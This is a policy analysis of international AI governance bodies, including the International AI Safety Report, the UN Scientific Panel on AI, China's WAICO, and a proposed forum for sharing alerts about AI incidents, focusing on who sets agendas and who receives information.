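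A country also needs people who can act on what a test or a warning reveals. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures from the *World Development Report 2026*, reported by Global Issues. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so at least 19 or so have no team.

The count suggests that wider sharing would not help every country equally, though it does not show how large or skilled the teams are. If the Network began sending warnings to all governments, a ministry in a high-income country could usually pass them to a team that knew what to do, while most low-income countries would first have to find someone who could interpret them.

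## Who writes the shared scientific assessment

A government that cannot test AI systems itself has to rely on other people's summaries of the research. Two international bodies write such summaries. Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) after the Bletchley summit, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) in 2025, and its 40 members presented their first report in July 2026 at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Both assess evidence and make no policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel.

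### The Safety Report: a chair with the last word

According to the UK government (2025), Britain, as host of the summit, commissioned Bengio to chair the report and agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they found a long-term home for the report.

The rules for the first edition are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process for the second edition. Taken together, the two documents give these steps:

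1. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, with advice from the secretariat.
2. The writers draft the chapters, and outside specialists review them.
3. An Expert Advisory Panel, to which each participating government nominates one person, comments on the combined draft. So do the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups.
4. If the governments' nominees disagree, the chair and the secretariat look for consensus. If they fail, the chair decides.
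5. A nominee who still disagrees can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Governments can therefore comment but not veto. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* names 28 national nominees in its July 2025 list of advisers. At least half of them worked for ministries or government agencies, so not all the nominees are independent scientists.

The rules do not restrict writers by nationality or employer. Of the second edition's 33 writers, 30 worked for organisations in North America or Western Europe, one worked for Beijing-based Concordia AI, and two were independent. Eighteen companies reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and smaller African firms such as Digital Umuganda and Qhala.

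Nine of the secretariat's 14 staff came from Britain's AISI and five from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. Britain owns the copyright and presumably pays for much of the work.

### The UN Panel: 40 members and no government approval

The UN Panel's founding resolution passed without a vote on 26 August 2025, but governments had argued over how much say they should have in choosing members. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI.

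The membership rules changed between drafts. The United Nations (2025) draft from June required "due consideration" of governments' nominations and allowed at most two members of the same nationality. A United Nations (2025) draft from July contained neither rule and limited only the number of members from the same organisation. The final text (UN General Assembly, 2025) restored both rules, kept the limit on organisations, and also excluded UN employees.

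The open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The UN Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. At their first meeting, in March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

The resolution confines the Panel to non-military AI and calls for an annual report on opportunities, risks and impacts. Within those limits, the members choose the questions and may also publish briefs on subjects of their choice. They approve their own text, and neither the UN nor its member states can change it.

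This is very different from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments help to define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary line by line. The UK government named the IPCC as an inspiration for the Safety Report's rules, but did not give governments the same power of approval.

Governments that belong to the smaller forum have better access to drafts. A Kenyan nominee could comment on the Safety Report before publication, but no government, including Kenya's, had the right to review the UN Panel's text. The UN process therefore treated governments more equally but gave each of them less information.

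The UN Panel's secretariat is in the UN technology office led by Amandeep Singh Gill. Oweke reports that member states had not wanted to give that office the job and preferred a group drawn from several UN agencies. In practice, Gill's office coordinates and other agencies supply some of the staff. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the report, and answered to the Panel on its content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund gave money or other support.

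The table compares the regions each body drew its people from. Writers are counted by the location of their organisation, and the two independents are excluded.

| UN regional group | UN member states | States that nominated Safety Report advisers | Safety Report writers | UN Panel members, by nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
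| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 13 | 30 | 15 |

The Safety Report's advisers look fairly international, but its writers are almost entirely Western. The UN Panel is much broader, although the Western group still holds 38% of its seats while making up only 15% of the UN's member states.

A member's nationality also does not always match where they work. Rita Orji, the Nigerian member, is a professor in Canada, and Adji Bousso Dieng, from Senegal, teaches at Princeton. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. At most two members can be American, so at least two of those four are counted under other countries.

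The two bodies partly overlap. Besides Bengio, three members of the UN Panel had roles in the 2026 Safety Report: Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee. Gill was the UN's nominee in 2025.

### Which governments supported each body

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) lists advisers nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union. The nations include China and India but not the United States, which was still on the list in July 2025, with a lawyer from its Department of Commerce as nominee. Bengio said that the American government had commented on earlier versions but declined to back the final one. It is unclear whether the government objected to the findings or was just withdrawing from international projects.

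American opposition to the UN Panel was more open. In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 proposed members, although the resolution that created the Panel had passed without one. The result was 117 in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay, according to the official record, the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

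The American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the nominee's links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Their objections differed, so the four states that did not vote yes were not a bloc of opponents.

A yes vote did not endorse any findings, because the Panel had not yet written any. Nominating an adviser to the Safety Report is not an endorsement either. The Safety Report states that its text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

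### What the two reports cover

| | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About a year, with planning from February 2025 | Three months after the first meeting |
| Length before references | About 150 pages | About 45 pages |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Benefits | Acknowledged, but not the subject of a chapter | A section on science, health, education and agriculture |
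| Differences between countries | Figures on the use of AI by region | Several sections, with examples from poorer countries |
| Disagreement | Expert advisers could record objections, under the 2024 rules | "Broad consensus", with no individual objections |

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects after a consultation, on the grounds that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high and that the UN Panel would cover the wider effects.

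Because the UN Panel covers more subjects, its report includes some evidence that a report on frontier risk would have no reason to discuss. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. While practising mathematics, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than students without one, and those with a specially designed AI tutor did 127% better. In a later assessment, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than expected, while the tutor's guided hints reduced this harm. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but it prevented blindness only because a network of clinics could treat the people it identified.

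The UN Panel's report covers conflicts between studies better than conflicts between the Panel's own members. Its economics section shows, for example, that employment fell by about 15% in relative terms among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. But the report does not show whether any of the 40 members thought it too alarming or too mild. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise this "smoothed" consensus because the Panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement. The Panel had very little time to do better. It held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and its first full report is not due until 2027.

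### One shared question: how fast is AI improving?

Both reports discuss the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put this at about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The UN Panel cited a study that found this length doubled every four to seven months.

These figures are easier to compare as yearly growth. If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, so doubling every seven months gives a factor of about 3.3, and doubling every four months gives 8. The Safety Report's figures imply a factor of a little over 3, close to the slow end of the UN Panel's range.

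The two assessments differ more in their conclusions than in their numbers. Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030. The UN Panel says that progress has not slowed and may be speeding up, and its long-term outlook includes self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology". The Panel had five more months of data, including a comparison in which task length had been doubling almost 50% faster since October 2024. The assessments therefore don't contradict each other on recent progress, but the Panel is more confident about the future.

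The two reports' agreement on the recent past is weaker confirmation than it looks because both rely on much of the same research, and the UN Panel cites the Safety Report at least seven times. The Panel also borrows the Safety Report's idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can lock in rules that do not work and waiting can leave people exposed to harm. However, the Panel's summary mentions only the danger of acting too late.

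### Where concentration could distort knowledge

A small or uniform group of authors may ask too few questions. The Safety Report did narrow its scope, but its authors explained why and another body took over the missing subjects, so this did less harm than it would have if the Safety Report were the only assessment. Tucker and colleagues see a similar problem at the UN. They think the Panel's report favours frontier AI and catastrophic risk because some of the Panel's most prominent members study them. This is plausible, as the Panel has not explained how it ranked its subjects. But only three of the report's eight main evidence sections are mostly about frontier developers, testing or agents. The others cover subjects such as languages, inequality, disinformation and children's rights.

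Missing languages and settings have clearer effects. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A reviewer who reads only English would not notice the error. The previous section's multilingual tests showed a similar problem with safeguards.

Most economic studies of AI are about the United States, Europe and office work done in English, which makes it easy to mistake a national finding for a general one. For example, the economics section of the UN Panel's report says that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, and does not mention the United States. A labour minister in Senegal who read only the summary could easily apply the figure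 to Senegal. It is not known whether any government has made worse policy because of such an error.

Broader membership would not fully solve this. The UN Panel is limited to synthesising existing research. Its eight African members can find neglected studies and question careless generalisations, but they cannot use the Panel to conduct new research where none exists. The Panel also repeats the mistaken claim that 118 countries take no part in major discussions of AI governance, which shows that a diverse group can still copy an error from a familiar source.

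Companies hold much of the evidence that neither body can collect for itself. The UN Panel, citing the Safety Report, says that government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. In 2025, institutions in the United States and China produced 94 of the 107 AI models that one index listed as notable, and companies produced 91% of the total. Even the number of people who use AI is uncertain, because no company publishes figures that can be combined with its competitors'.

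Tucker and colleagues object that the UN Panel criticises developers for assessing themselves but then relies on their evidence. The Panel's pages on cyberattacks support the complaint, since they draw heavily on Anthropic's account of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. Some company evidence can be checked, however. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model and reported 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders can inspect many of those fixes, but they cannot see how often the model failed or which results Anthropic left out.

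It is harder to say which way this selection pushes the findings, because a developer may hide a dangerous result to avoid regulation or publish an impressive one to attract customers. The documented effect is dependence on the companies. The selection may also bias the findings consistently towards alarm or reassurance, but this has not been shown.

People who had no part in an assessment may also distrust it. The Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, has repeatedly asked for fair inclusion in AI governance, and Iran asked for developing countries' voices to be heard. These statements show that governments want seats, but not that they reject findings written without them. The United States most clearly refused its support, even though it had two nationals on the UN Panel, a nominee at the Safety Report until at least July 2025, and more leading developers than any other country.

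Distrust can also come from poor disclosure. Members of the UN Panel must declare their interests, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel had not published individual declarations, or the size of donations and any conditions attached. They say this is not evidence of improper influence. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea. Britain, which voted for the Panel's members, had also urged them to agree on and publish procedures for handling evidence and differences of opinion.

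The IPCC is a poor guide to whether these bodies will earn trust. It spends six or seven years on each assessment and gives governments a formal role in approving it, which may make them less likely to disown the result. The UN Panel must report every year, and governments have no such role in approving its reports. Climate researchers can also share and repeat many of their measurements, while much of the evidence about frontier AI comes from models that their owners can change or withdraw.

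### The case for a small expert group

There are good reasons to have a small group write the assessment. The UN Panel concedes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A small team led by one person can also work quickly. The Safety Report's team published two interim updates between its first and second editions, which would have been difficult if 30 governments had needed to approve each sentence.

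Limits on nationality can exclude good candidates. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* warned that the UN's limit of two members per nationality might shut out some of the world's best researchers. The limit matters for the United States, whose institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable models but whose citizens can hold only 5% of the seats. China, with 35 of the models, has the same limit. But the Panel's subject is wider than building models, and a specialist in Kenyan clinics or children's use of chatbots may know more about some of its questions than another engineer from California. The 2,600 applications suggest there were plenty of candidates, but they don't show how many were qualified.

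Confidential access is a weaker reason to keep the group of authors small. A government institute that tests an unreleased model may need to limit who sees the results, but the Safety Report and the UN Panel mainly summarise research that others can read. Authors who have worked inside a company or a testing institute can still judge published claims better, and may notice what those claims omit. That is a reason to include some of them as writers or reviewers, but it does not explain why 30 of the 31 Safety Report writers with a listed employer worked in the same group of countries.

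## How to choose members, agenda rules and information rules for a new forum

The expertise argument for a small group of authors also applies to forums that act on the authors' findings, so a forum's founders have to decide how small it should be. Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* set out the arguments on both sides shortly before the Bletchley summit. The Global South is a loose group of developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

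### What small groups do well

Adan gives three reasons why rich countries prefer to meet among themselves. A small and similar group agrees faster. A few countries make most of the frontier AI, so they can reduce most of the risk by themselves. And rules that start in a small group can spread later. Defenders of small forums add confidentiality, which was the practical argument for Bletchley's closed session on testing.

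Small forums are sometimes faster than large ones, but not always. The G7 wrote its Hiroshima code in a little over five months, while the UN took almost two years to get from the Global Digital Compact to the first meeting of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But the Network, with ten members, took 20 months from its launch to issue its first guidance document. And four months after Macron announced a G7 platform for frontier AI standards, the G7 had not settled what the platform would be. Small groups seem to be fast when their members already want the same thing.

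The argument from capability supports a forum built around the United States and China, because most notable AI models come from those two countries. No such forum exists, and neither the G7 nor the Network includes China. Forming one would be difficult because the U.S. and Chinese governments find it hardest to share information.

Adan's examples of rules that spread are the European Union's data protection law, which other countries copied, and the global minimum tax on companies, which began in the OECD and the G20 and now involves more than 130 countries. Both came with an incentive. Foreign companies wanted access to the European market, and a country that ignores the minimum tax can lose revenue to one that applies it. Guidance on testing AI gives outsiders no such incentive.

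Confidentiality is a good reason to limit who sees an unreleased model or a working method of attack, but a much weaker reason to limit who can propose an agenda item, since a proposal reveals no trade secrets.

### What early inclusion can bring

Adan's main argument for inclusion is that rich countries will need the others later. AI capabilities spread as development gets cheaper, and for some risks a gap in one country is enough to expose all the others, for example if it lets someone publish an AI tool that helps design biological weapons. Adan also argues that governments are more likely to keep rules they helped write, and that early talks that exclude some governments may settle on a framing those governments will never accept.

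The Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which rich countries negotiated with few others in the room, failed mainly because of opposition within the countries negotiating them. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012 after large protests in Europe. Adan attributes both failures to mistrust among the countries left out, but they are better evidence that secrecy can turn a forum's own voters against it.

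The evidence from recent AI diplomacy is mixed. India went from guest at Bletchley to host in Delhi, but Brazil, another Bletchley guest, did not sign the Seoul statement six months later. An invitation alone evidently doesn't secure much commitment. India's share in running the summits may have mattered more, although India also had more ambition and money than most guests.

The evidence on expertise is better. Adan points to countries whose workers label data for AI companies and whose officials face problems that rarely arise in rich countries. The Network's joint tests support this, since Kenyan reviewers could spot errors in Kiswahili that the automatic judge missed.

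Adan's last argument is the ethical one that people who will live with a decision should have a say in it. Experiments can't test this principle, and it doesn't specify what kind of say people should have. They might vote on which tests to run, for example. But a government whose banks use a faulty model has a more urgent claim to be told about the fault than to vote.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

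Adan also predicted that countries left out by the West might join a competing coalition, and named China as the likely organiser. In July 2025 China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The proposal did not win formal approval at first, according to MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based.

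Eight more countries signed at the end of that month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership. China became the first to ratify the agreement when its legislature's standing committee voted to do so on 6 November. Three days later its foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organisation running, and invited more countries to join, Xinhua reported.

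WAICO is a plurilateral forum, although Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) calls it global. It is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. Its first priority is to build AI capacity in developing countries through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It also plans to match countries that need AI services with those that supply them, and to support the UN's role. According to Xinhua's account of the agreement, members can still work with anyone else, and the organisation will put no "unnecessary" limits on their AI development.

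The same account lists decision procedures and membership among the subjects the agreement covers, but does not describe the rules. So it is unclear whether Togo, for example, could put an item on the agenda over China's objection. Members are supposed to be equals, but China proposed the organisation, hosts it and has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Togo and the other seven July signatories also joined after the text was final.

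Chinese officials and newspapers present WAICO as an answer to exclusion. President Xi Jinping said that it responds to the call of the Global South, and a commentary in China's *Economic Daily* cites developing countries' serious under-representation as part of the background. Published accounts name 21 of the 38 members. Three of those 21 (Brazil, China and Indonesia), or 14%, were at Bletchley, the same share as for all UN members. By this rough measure, WAICO's members were no more excluded than countries in general.

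A broader measure gives the exclusion argument a little more support. At least six of the 21 (the same three plus Georgia, Russia and Serbia) had taken part in one of the seven initiatives that the UN advisory body counted. So up to 15, or 71%, were party to none, compared with 61% of all UN members. The difference is small, and identifying the 17 members that the accounts don't name could remove or double it.

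The dates also make it less likely that China founded a rival body simply in reaction to Western summits. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, before Britain left China out of Bletchley's second day. China's older exclusions from the OECD and the G7 may still have influenced its policy. The American ban on foreign users of two Anthropic models came a month before the signing and probably made China's offer more attractive, but negotiators must have written most of the agreement by then.

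WAICO's offer is enough to explain why many members joined. A country that joins gets training, technology and better relations with China, and gives up nothing. Brazil and Indonesia can belong to WAICO and still attend the next AI summit. Its members have not had to choose a side, and inviting more countries to Western forums would therefore not have prevented WAICO. WAICO would become a rival if it set its own safety standards and its members accepted only those.

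### The UN's Global Dialogue

Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, had first met in Geneva in July 2026, the same month.

Governments set the Dialogue's agenda in two stages. The General Assembly's resolution of August 2025 listed the broad subjects, including safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity, human rights, and how different national rules can work together. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, then chose the meeting's themes in consultation with governments. This process gives small states a better chance to influence the agenda than private planning by a summit host does. But the list is so broad that nearly any government could find its own concerns on it, which makes agreement on any one subject less likely.

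Under the resolution, the Dialogue produces only a summary by the co-chairs instead of a negotiated text, so no government had to accept or block an obligation. Participants heard the UN Panel's first report, but in November Guterres was still asking UN members to begin talks on a framework for AI risks, so the Dialogue had not started them.

Its openness only partly explains its weak result. The same universal group of states created the UN Panel, with detailed rules on who could sit on it, in under a year. Governments can evidently agree at the UN on institutions that bind nobody. It is untested whether they could agree there on rules for companies that are mostly American and Chinese.

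### Eight options and a core of sixteen

There are several options between letting the host choose the participants and inviting all 193 UN member states. For the AI summits, Velasco and colleagues compare four ways to select participants and four ways to set the agenda.

| Decision | Option | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Host's choice | The host invites, perhaps after asking the previous and next hosts | Guest lists change, and the host may favour friends |
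| Participants | Curated membership | States join if they meet published criteria | Members argue over the criteria, and a few may dominate |
| Participants | Blended | A permanent core, plus guests of the host | Tension between the core and the guests |
| Participants | Universal | Any state may come | Slow decisions and weaker texts |
| Agenda | Host-led | The host picks the subjects | Work stops when the host changes |
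| Agenda | Several workstreams | Governments, companies and others run parallel groups | Hard to coordinate, and expensive |
| Agenda | Coordinated succession | Three hosts in a row share a plan for about 18 months | The largest of the three may dominate |
| Agenda | Steering committee | An international group sets priorities | Outsiders on it may be tokens |

One proposal combines different approaches in a forum with two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Its members would be states that meet criteria such as AI capability, jurisdiction over leading developers, expert talent or a regulatory framework, and major companies would be observers. Track 2 would bring together a wider group of countries to discuss how AI can serve the public interest. A troika of hosts would keep the work going from year to year. A committee of Track 1 members would maintain a multi-year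 plan and set the Track 1 agenda, while the host would set the agenda for Track 2.

The study suggests 16 possible members for Track 1: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 15 states make up 8% of the UN's membership and had about 47% of the world's population in 2023, with China and India accounting for three-quarters of that share. They include the home countries of all the developers on the earlier short list. The European Union and its members would hold six of the 16 places. Africa and Latin America would have none, and Kenya is the only Network member not on the list.

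The criteria do not clearly produce this list. Velasco and colleagues do not publish scores, and a regulatory framework that is still "developing" could qualify Brazil or Kenya as easily as Spain. They mention geographical diversity when they first discuss possible criteria but leave it out of the criteria they propose for Track 1. Capability is also hard to measure. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) reports about 500 data centres in Germany and about 369 in China, so a rule based on that count would rank Germany above China, the world's second AI power.

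The list also affects who can host. Velasco and colleagues want the summit to rotate between regions, with Track 1 countries in each region bidding for it. With these 16 members, no African or Latin American country could bid, and neither could Switzerland, which will host the next summit.

One objection is that Track 2 countries would have no say over risk. They could discuss AI in hospitals and schools, but Track 1 would decide what to do about models that might help someone attack a hospital. The study also recommends concentrating political declarations on Track 1, and the committee that can propose guests for Track 2 is made up of Track 1 members.

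Velasco and colleagues accept that a small group may look illegitimate. They argue that a smaller group is more likely to reach agreements that governments act on, and that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with wider AI questions, so the summits need not repeat that work. Under their proposal, the forum would also review its criteria periodically and keep in regular contact with the UN.

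The first part is reasonable, apart from the reservations about speed above. The second is only a partial answer, because a seat in Geneva gives a country no influence over what Track 1 decides about frontier models. It would help to let Track 2 countries put one item on every Track 1 agenda and receive a written reply. This would take perhaps an hour of each meeting, and the core members would still control the decision.

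### What Global South governments and Chinese authors ask for

Developing countries care about who controls risk policy partly because it could hold them back. At the UN, Pakistan warned that deliberately slowing AI development ("pacing") could turn into gatekeeping. If a few governments set a capability limit and decide who may exceed it, the companies already near the limit keep their lead. Adan had similarly argued that rules centred on the spread of technology would look like a threat to economic development.

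The warning describes a real danger, since the American ban in June 2026 showed that one government can cut off foreign users overnight. But slowing the training of new frontier models would not by itself take any existing model away from a Pakistani hospital. A forum could address much of Pakistan's concern by deciding separately how fast developers may train new models and who may use the models already released. Pakistan has since joined WAICO, which promises its members no unnecessary constraints.

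Other demands concern means more than rules. The Group of 77 has asked for fair inclusion, while Barbados wanted the power to switch off a dangerous model. Cai and Guan, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, argue that the test of inclusion should be whether a country can evaluate models, control its own purchasing, build datasets and get computing power. They remark that it is "not difficult" to get developing countries onto a list of signatories. Their main proposals are:

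- a regular summit on AI capability and development;
- an international fund for building capacity;
- mutual recognition of regional testing tools and of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision;
- contract terms that stop a country from becoming locked in to one foreign supplier;
- a gradual timetable for countries with little capacity.

The evidence from the Network supports their main point, since Kenya had a seat and still could not run the tests. But when a country receives capacity without a seat, the donor decides what to teach and which systems to supply. China is a likely donor, and the Fudan study appeared at the Shanghai conference where China launched WAICO.

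Cai and Guan also doubt that the Global South will act as one bloc. They divide it into four types: countries that put development first, such as most African Union members; countries that balance outside rules, as in Southeast Asia; countries strong enough to write their own rules, such as Brazil and India; and small states that depend on regional or UN bodies, such as the Pacific islands. They expect these countries to cooperate loosely on single issues, such as cheap computing power or data in local languages. If they are right, a single "Global South seat" would represent very little of the Global South.

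The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) favours a UN-centred framework and criticises export controls and "technological blockades". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the study with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Its contributors came from countries including Brazil, Germany, Russia and Sri Lanka, but everyone in its writing group worked for an institution in Beijing. A fairly narrow team can thus draft an argument for wider representation, as often happens in the West. Zeng also co-wrote the study that proposed the core of 16, so not all Chinese experts reject small groups.

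### A worked design: sharing alerts about serious AI incidents

A forum for incident alerts is a good test of these arguments, because a warning is useful even to countries with no AI industry but can be dangerous if misused. The Paris Call did not specify who would receive such warnings or how quickly. The hypothetical design below covers events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm and the same thing could happen in another country.

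The forum's main design choice is to separate who receives alerts from who runs the forum. Any state can receive alerts if it names an office that answers at all hours. A council of 15 states makes the rules.

| Rule | Choice | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | One seat for each state that is home to a frontier developer (now the United States, China and France), and 12 regional seats | Arguments every year over which developers count |
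| Regional seats | Three-year terms, four seats changing each year, no immediate second term | Members leave just as they become experienced |
| Decisions | Ten of 15 votes; new duties for developers also need two of the three home states | Two of those states can block stronger duties |
| Agenda | A troika of the previous, current and next chairs, from three different regions | Three governments must agree before each meeting |
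| Right to propose | Any state that receives alerts may propose an item; support from three states in two regions puts it on the agenda | Some meetings go to items the core members dislike |
| Drafting | Two states from different regions write the first draft and circulate it eight weeks ahead | Rules change slowly |
| Later joining | Any state may join the alert system by naming an office; no member can veto it | Hostile governments get the warnings too |
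| Review | The forum ends after three years unless ten council members renew it | Staff and companies hesitate to invest in it |

The 12 regional seats are divided in proportion to the size of the UN's regional groups. Africa's 54 states are 28% of the UN's members, which gives 3.36 seats. The same calculation gives 3.36 for Asia and the Pacific, 2.05 for Latin America and the Caribbean, 1.80 for the Western group and 1.43 for Eastern Europe. Rounding down fills ten seats, and the other two go to the groups with the largest remainders, so Africa and Asia and the Pacific get three seats each and the other groups get two each. Because Cai and Guan's types cut across regions, Africa, Asia and Latin America would each reserve one seat for a low-income or small island state. Otherwise the largest countries could keep winning the seats. The forum would have to pay for the delegations in the reserved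 seats.

Rotation would take 54 years to give every African state a turn, because three seats with three-year terms admit one new African member a year on average. This is the main reason for letting states without a seat propose agenda items. The voting rule also gives the regions some protection. A proposal needs ten votes, so six states can block it, and the African and Asian regional members together have six votes. In the proposer model, a seat changes the text only if its holder can block or amend it, and this council allows both.

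The home states are the hardest members to get. The United States has rejected global governance of AI, and China may not want to report accidents to a body on which its rival sits. The forum should therefore start once one of the three home states and 20 other states have joined, and it should accept reports directly from companies, testing institutes and governments. A developer in California could then send a warning even if the United States stayed out. But without legal backing from its home state, the developer could choose not to report an accident, and the forum would then learn about it from the news.

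The forum would share information at three levels. At the first, the public would receive a summary within 30 days, covering what happened and what others can learn from it. At the second, every participating government would learn within 24 hours which product and version were involved, what the signs of trouble are and what to do about them. The third level, which contains working attack methods, would be open only to the developer, the affected countries and laboratories that can fix the problem and keep the methods secret. Access to the third level would not depend on a state's place on the council, so a secure laboratory in Brazil could qualify when a council member's could not.

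Suppose a tester in Nairobi finds that a widely sold banking assistant reveals customers' balances when asked a certain way in Kiswahili. The Kenyan office reports it on Monday. By Tuesday, every participating government knows which version is affected and that banks should switch off the Kiswahili service. The exact wording of the attack goes to the developer and to Tanzania, where banks use the same product. The public summary, which leaves out the wording, appears once the developer has fixed the fault or after 30 days, whichever comes first.

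Second-level alerts will sometimes leak, so they should contain nothing that would cause great harm if a newspaper printed it. Suppose, for illustration, that each government has a one in a thousand chance of leaking an alert. If 190 governments receive it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^190, or about 17%, compared with 1.5% for 15 governments. The drawback of withholding sensitive details is that some governments will get advice without the evidence for it.

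The number of alerts also matters, because an office that receives too many will stop reading them. The World Internet Conference study reports over 7,900 recorded AI incidents in 2024, up from about 400 in 2019, using an OECD database built from news reports. Some of the rise surely reflects more reporting. The study also cites the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 cyberattacks in a year, of which 322, about 3%, hit several member states. If 3% of AI incidents also crossed borders, the forum would send around 230 alerts a year, or four or five a week. A ministry with a response team could manage that, but the forum would need shared regional desks for the low-income countries without one, and staffing each post around the clock takes at least five people.

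The review should use figures that the forum has collected from its first day: the median time from report to alert, the share of offices that confirmed receipt, the number of items from states without a seat, and how many of those items changed a rule. An outside group should check the figures, because the secretariat's jobs depend on the result of the review. Ending the forum automatically lets every large member demand concessions in the third year, but it also gives small members the only real leverage they will have, since six of them can refuse to renew a forum that has not served them.

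### Signs that a forum is failing

Signs of some problems would appear long before the review. Most of these signs could also have an innocent explanation, so each is weak evidence unless it recurs over several meetings.

- Nobody can explain an invitation. If the published criteria would admit a state that the forum left out, or exclude one that it let in, the real criterion is something else.
- Drafts arrive too late to amend. A capital needs weeks to consult its ministries, so a text that comes three days before the meeting is open for comment only in theory.
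- Guests never propose an item. They may be content, or have too few staff, or have learned that proposals go nowhere. Asking them privately is the cheapest way to find out.
- The same government writes every first draft. It may simply have the most experts, but the others should at least take turns.
- The troika turns down items without giving reasons.
- More and more material moves to the most restricted level, while the public summaries get shorter.
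- Governments read about incidents in the press before the alert reaches them.
- Regional seats stay empty, or the same official from a richer neighbour speaks for the whole region.
- Companies report only accidents that journalists have already found.

The secretariat could publish most of these figures each year with little effort. Late drafts are the easiest to check, since the secretariat needs to record only the dates when members received each text and when they had to decide on it.
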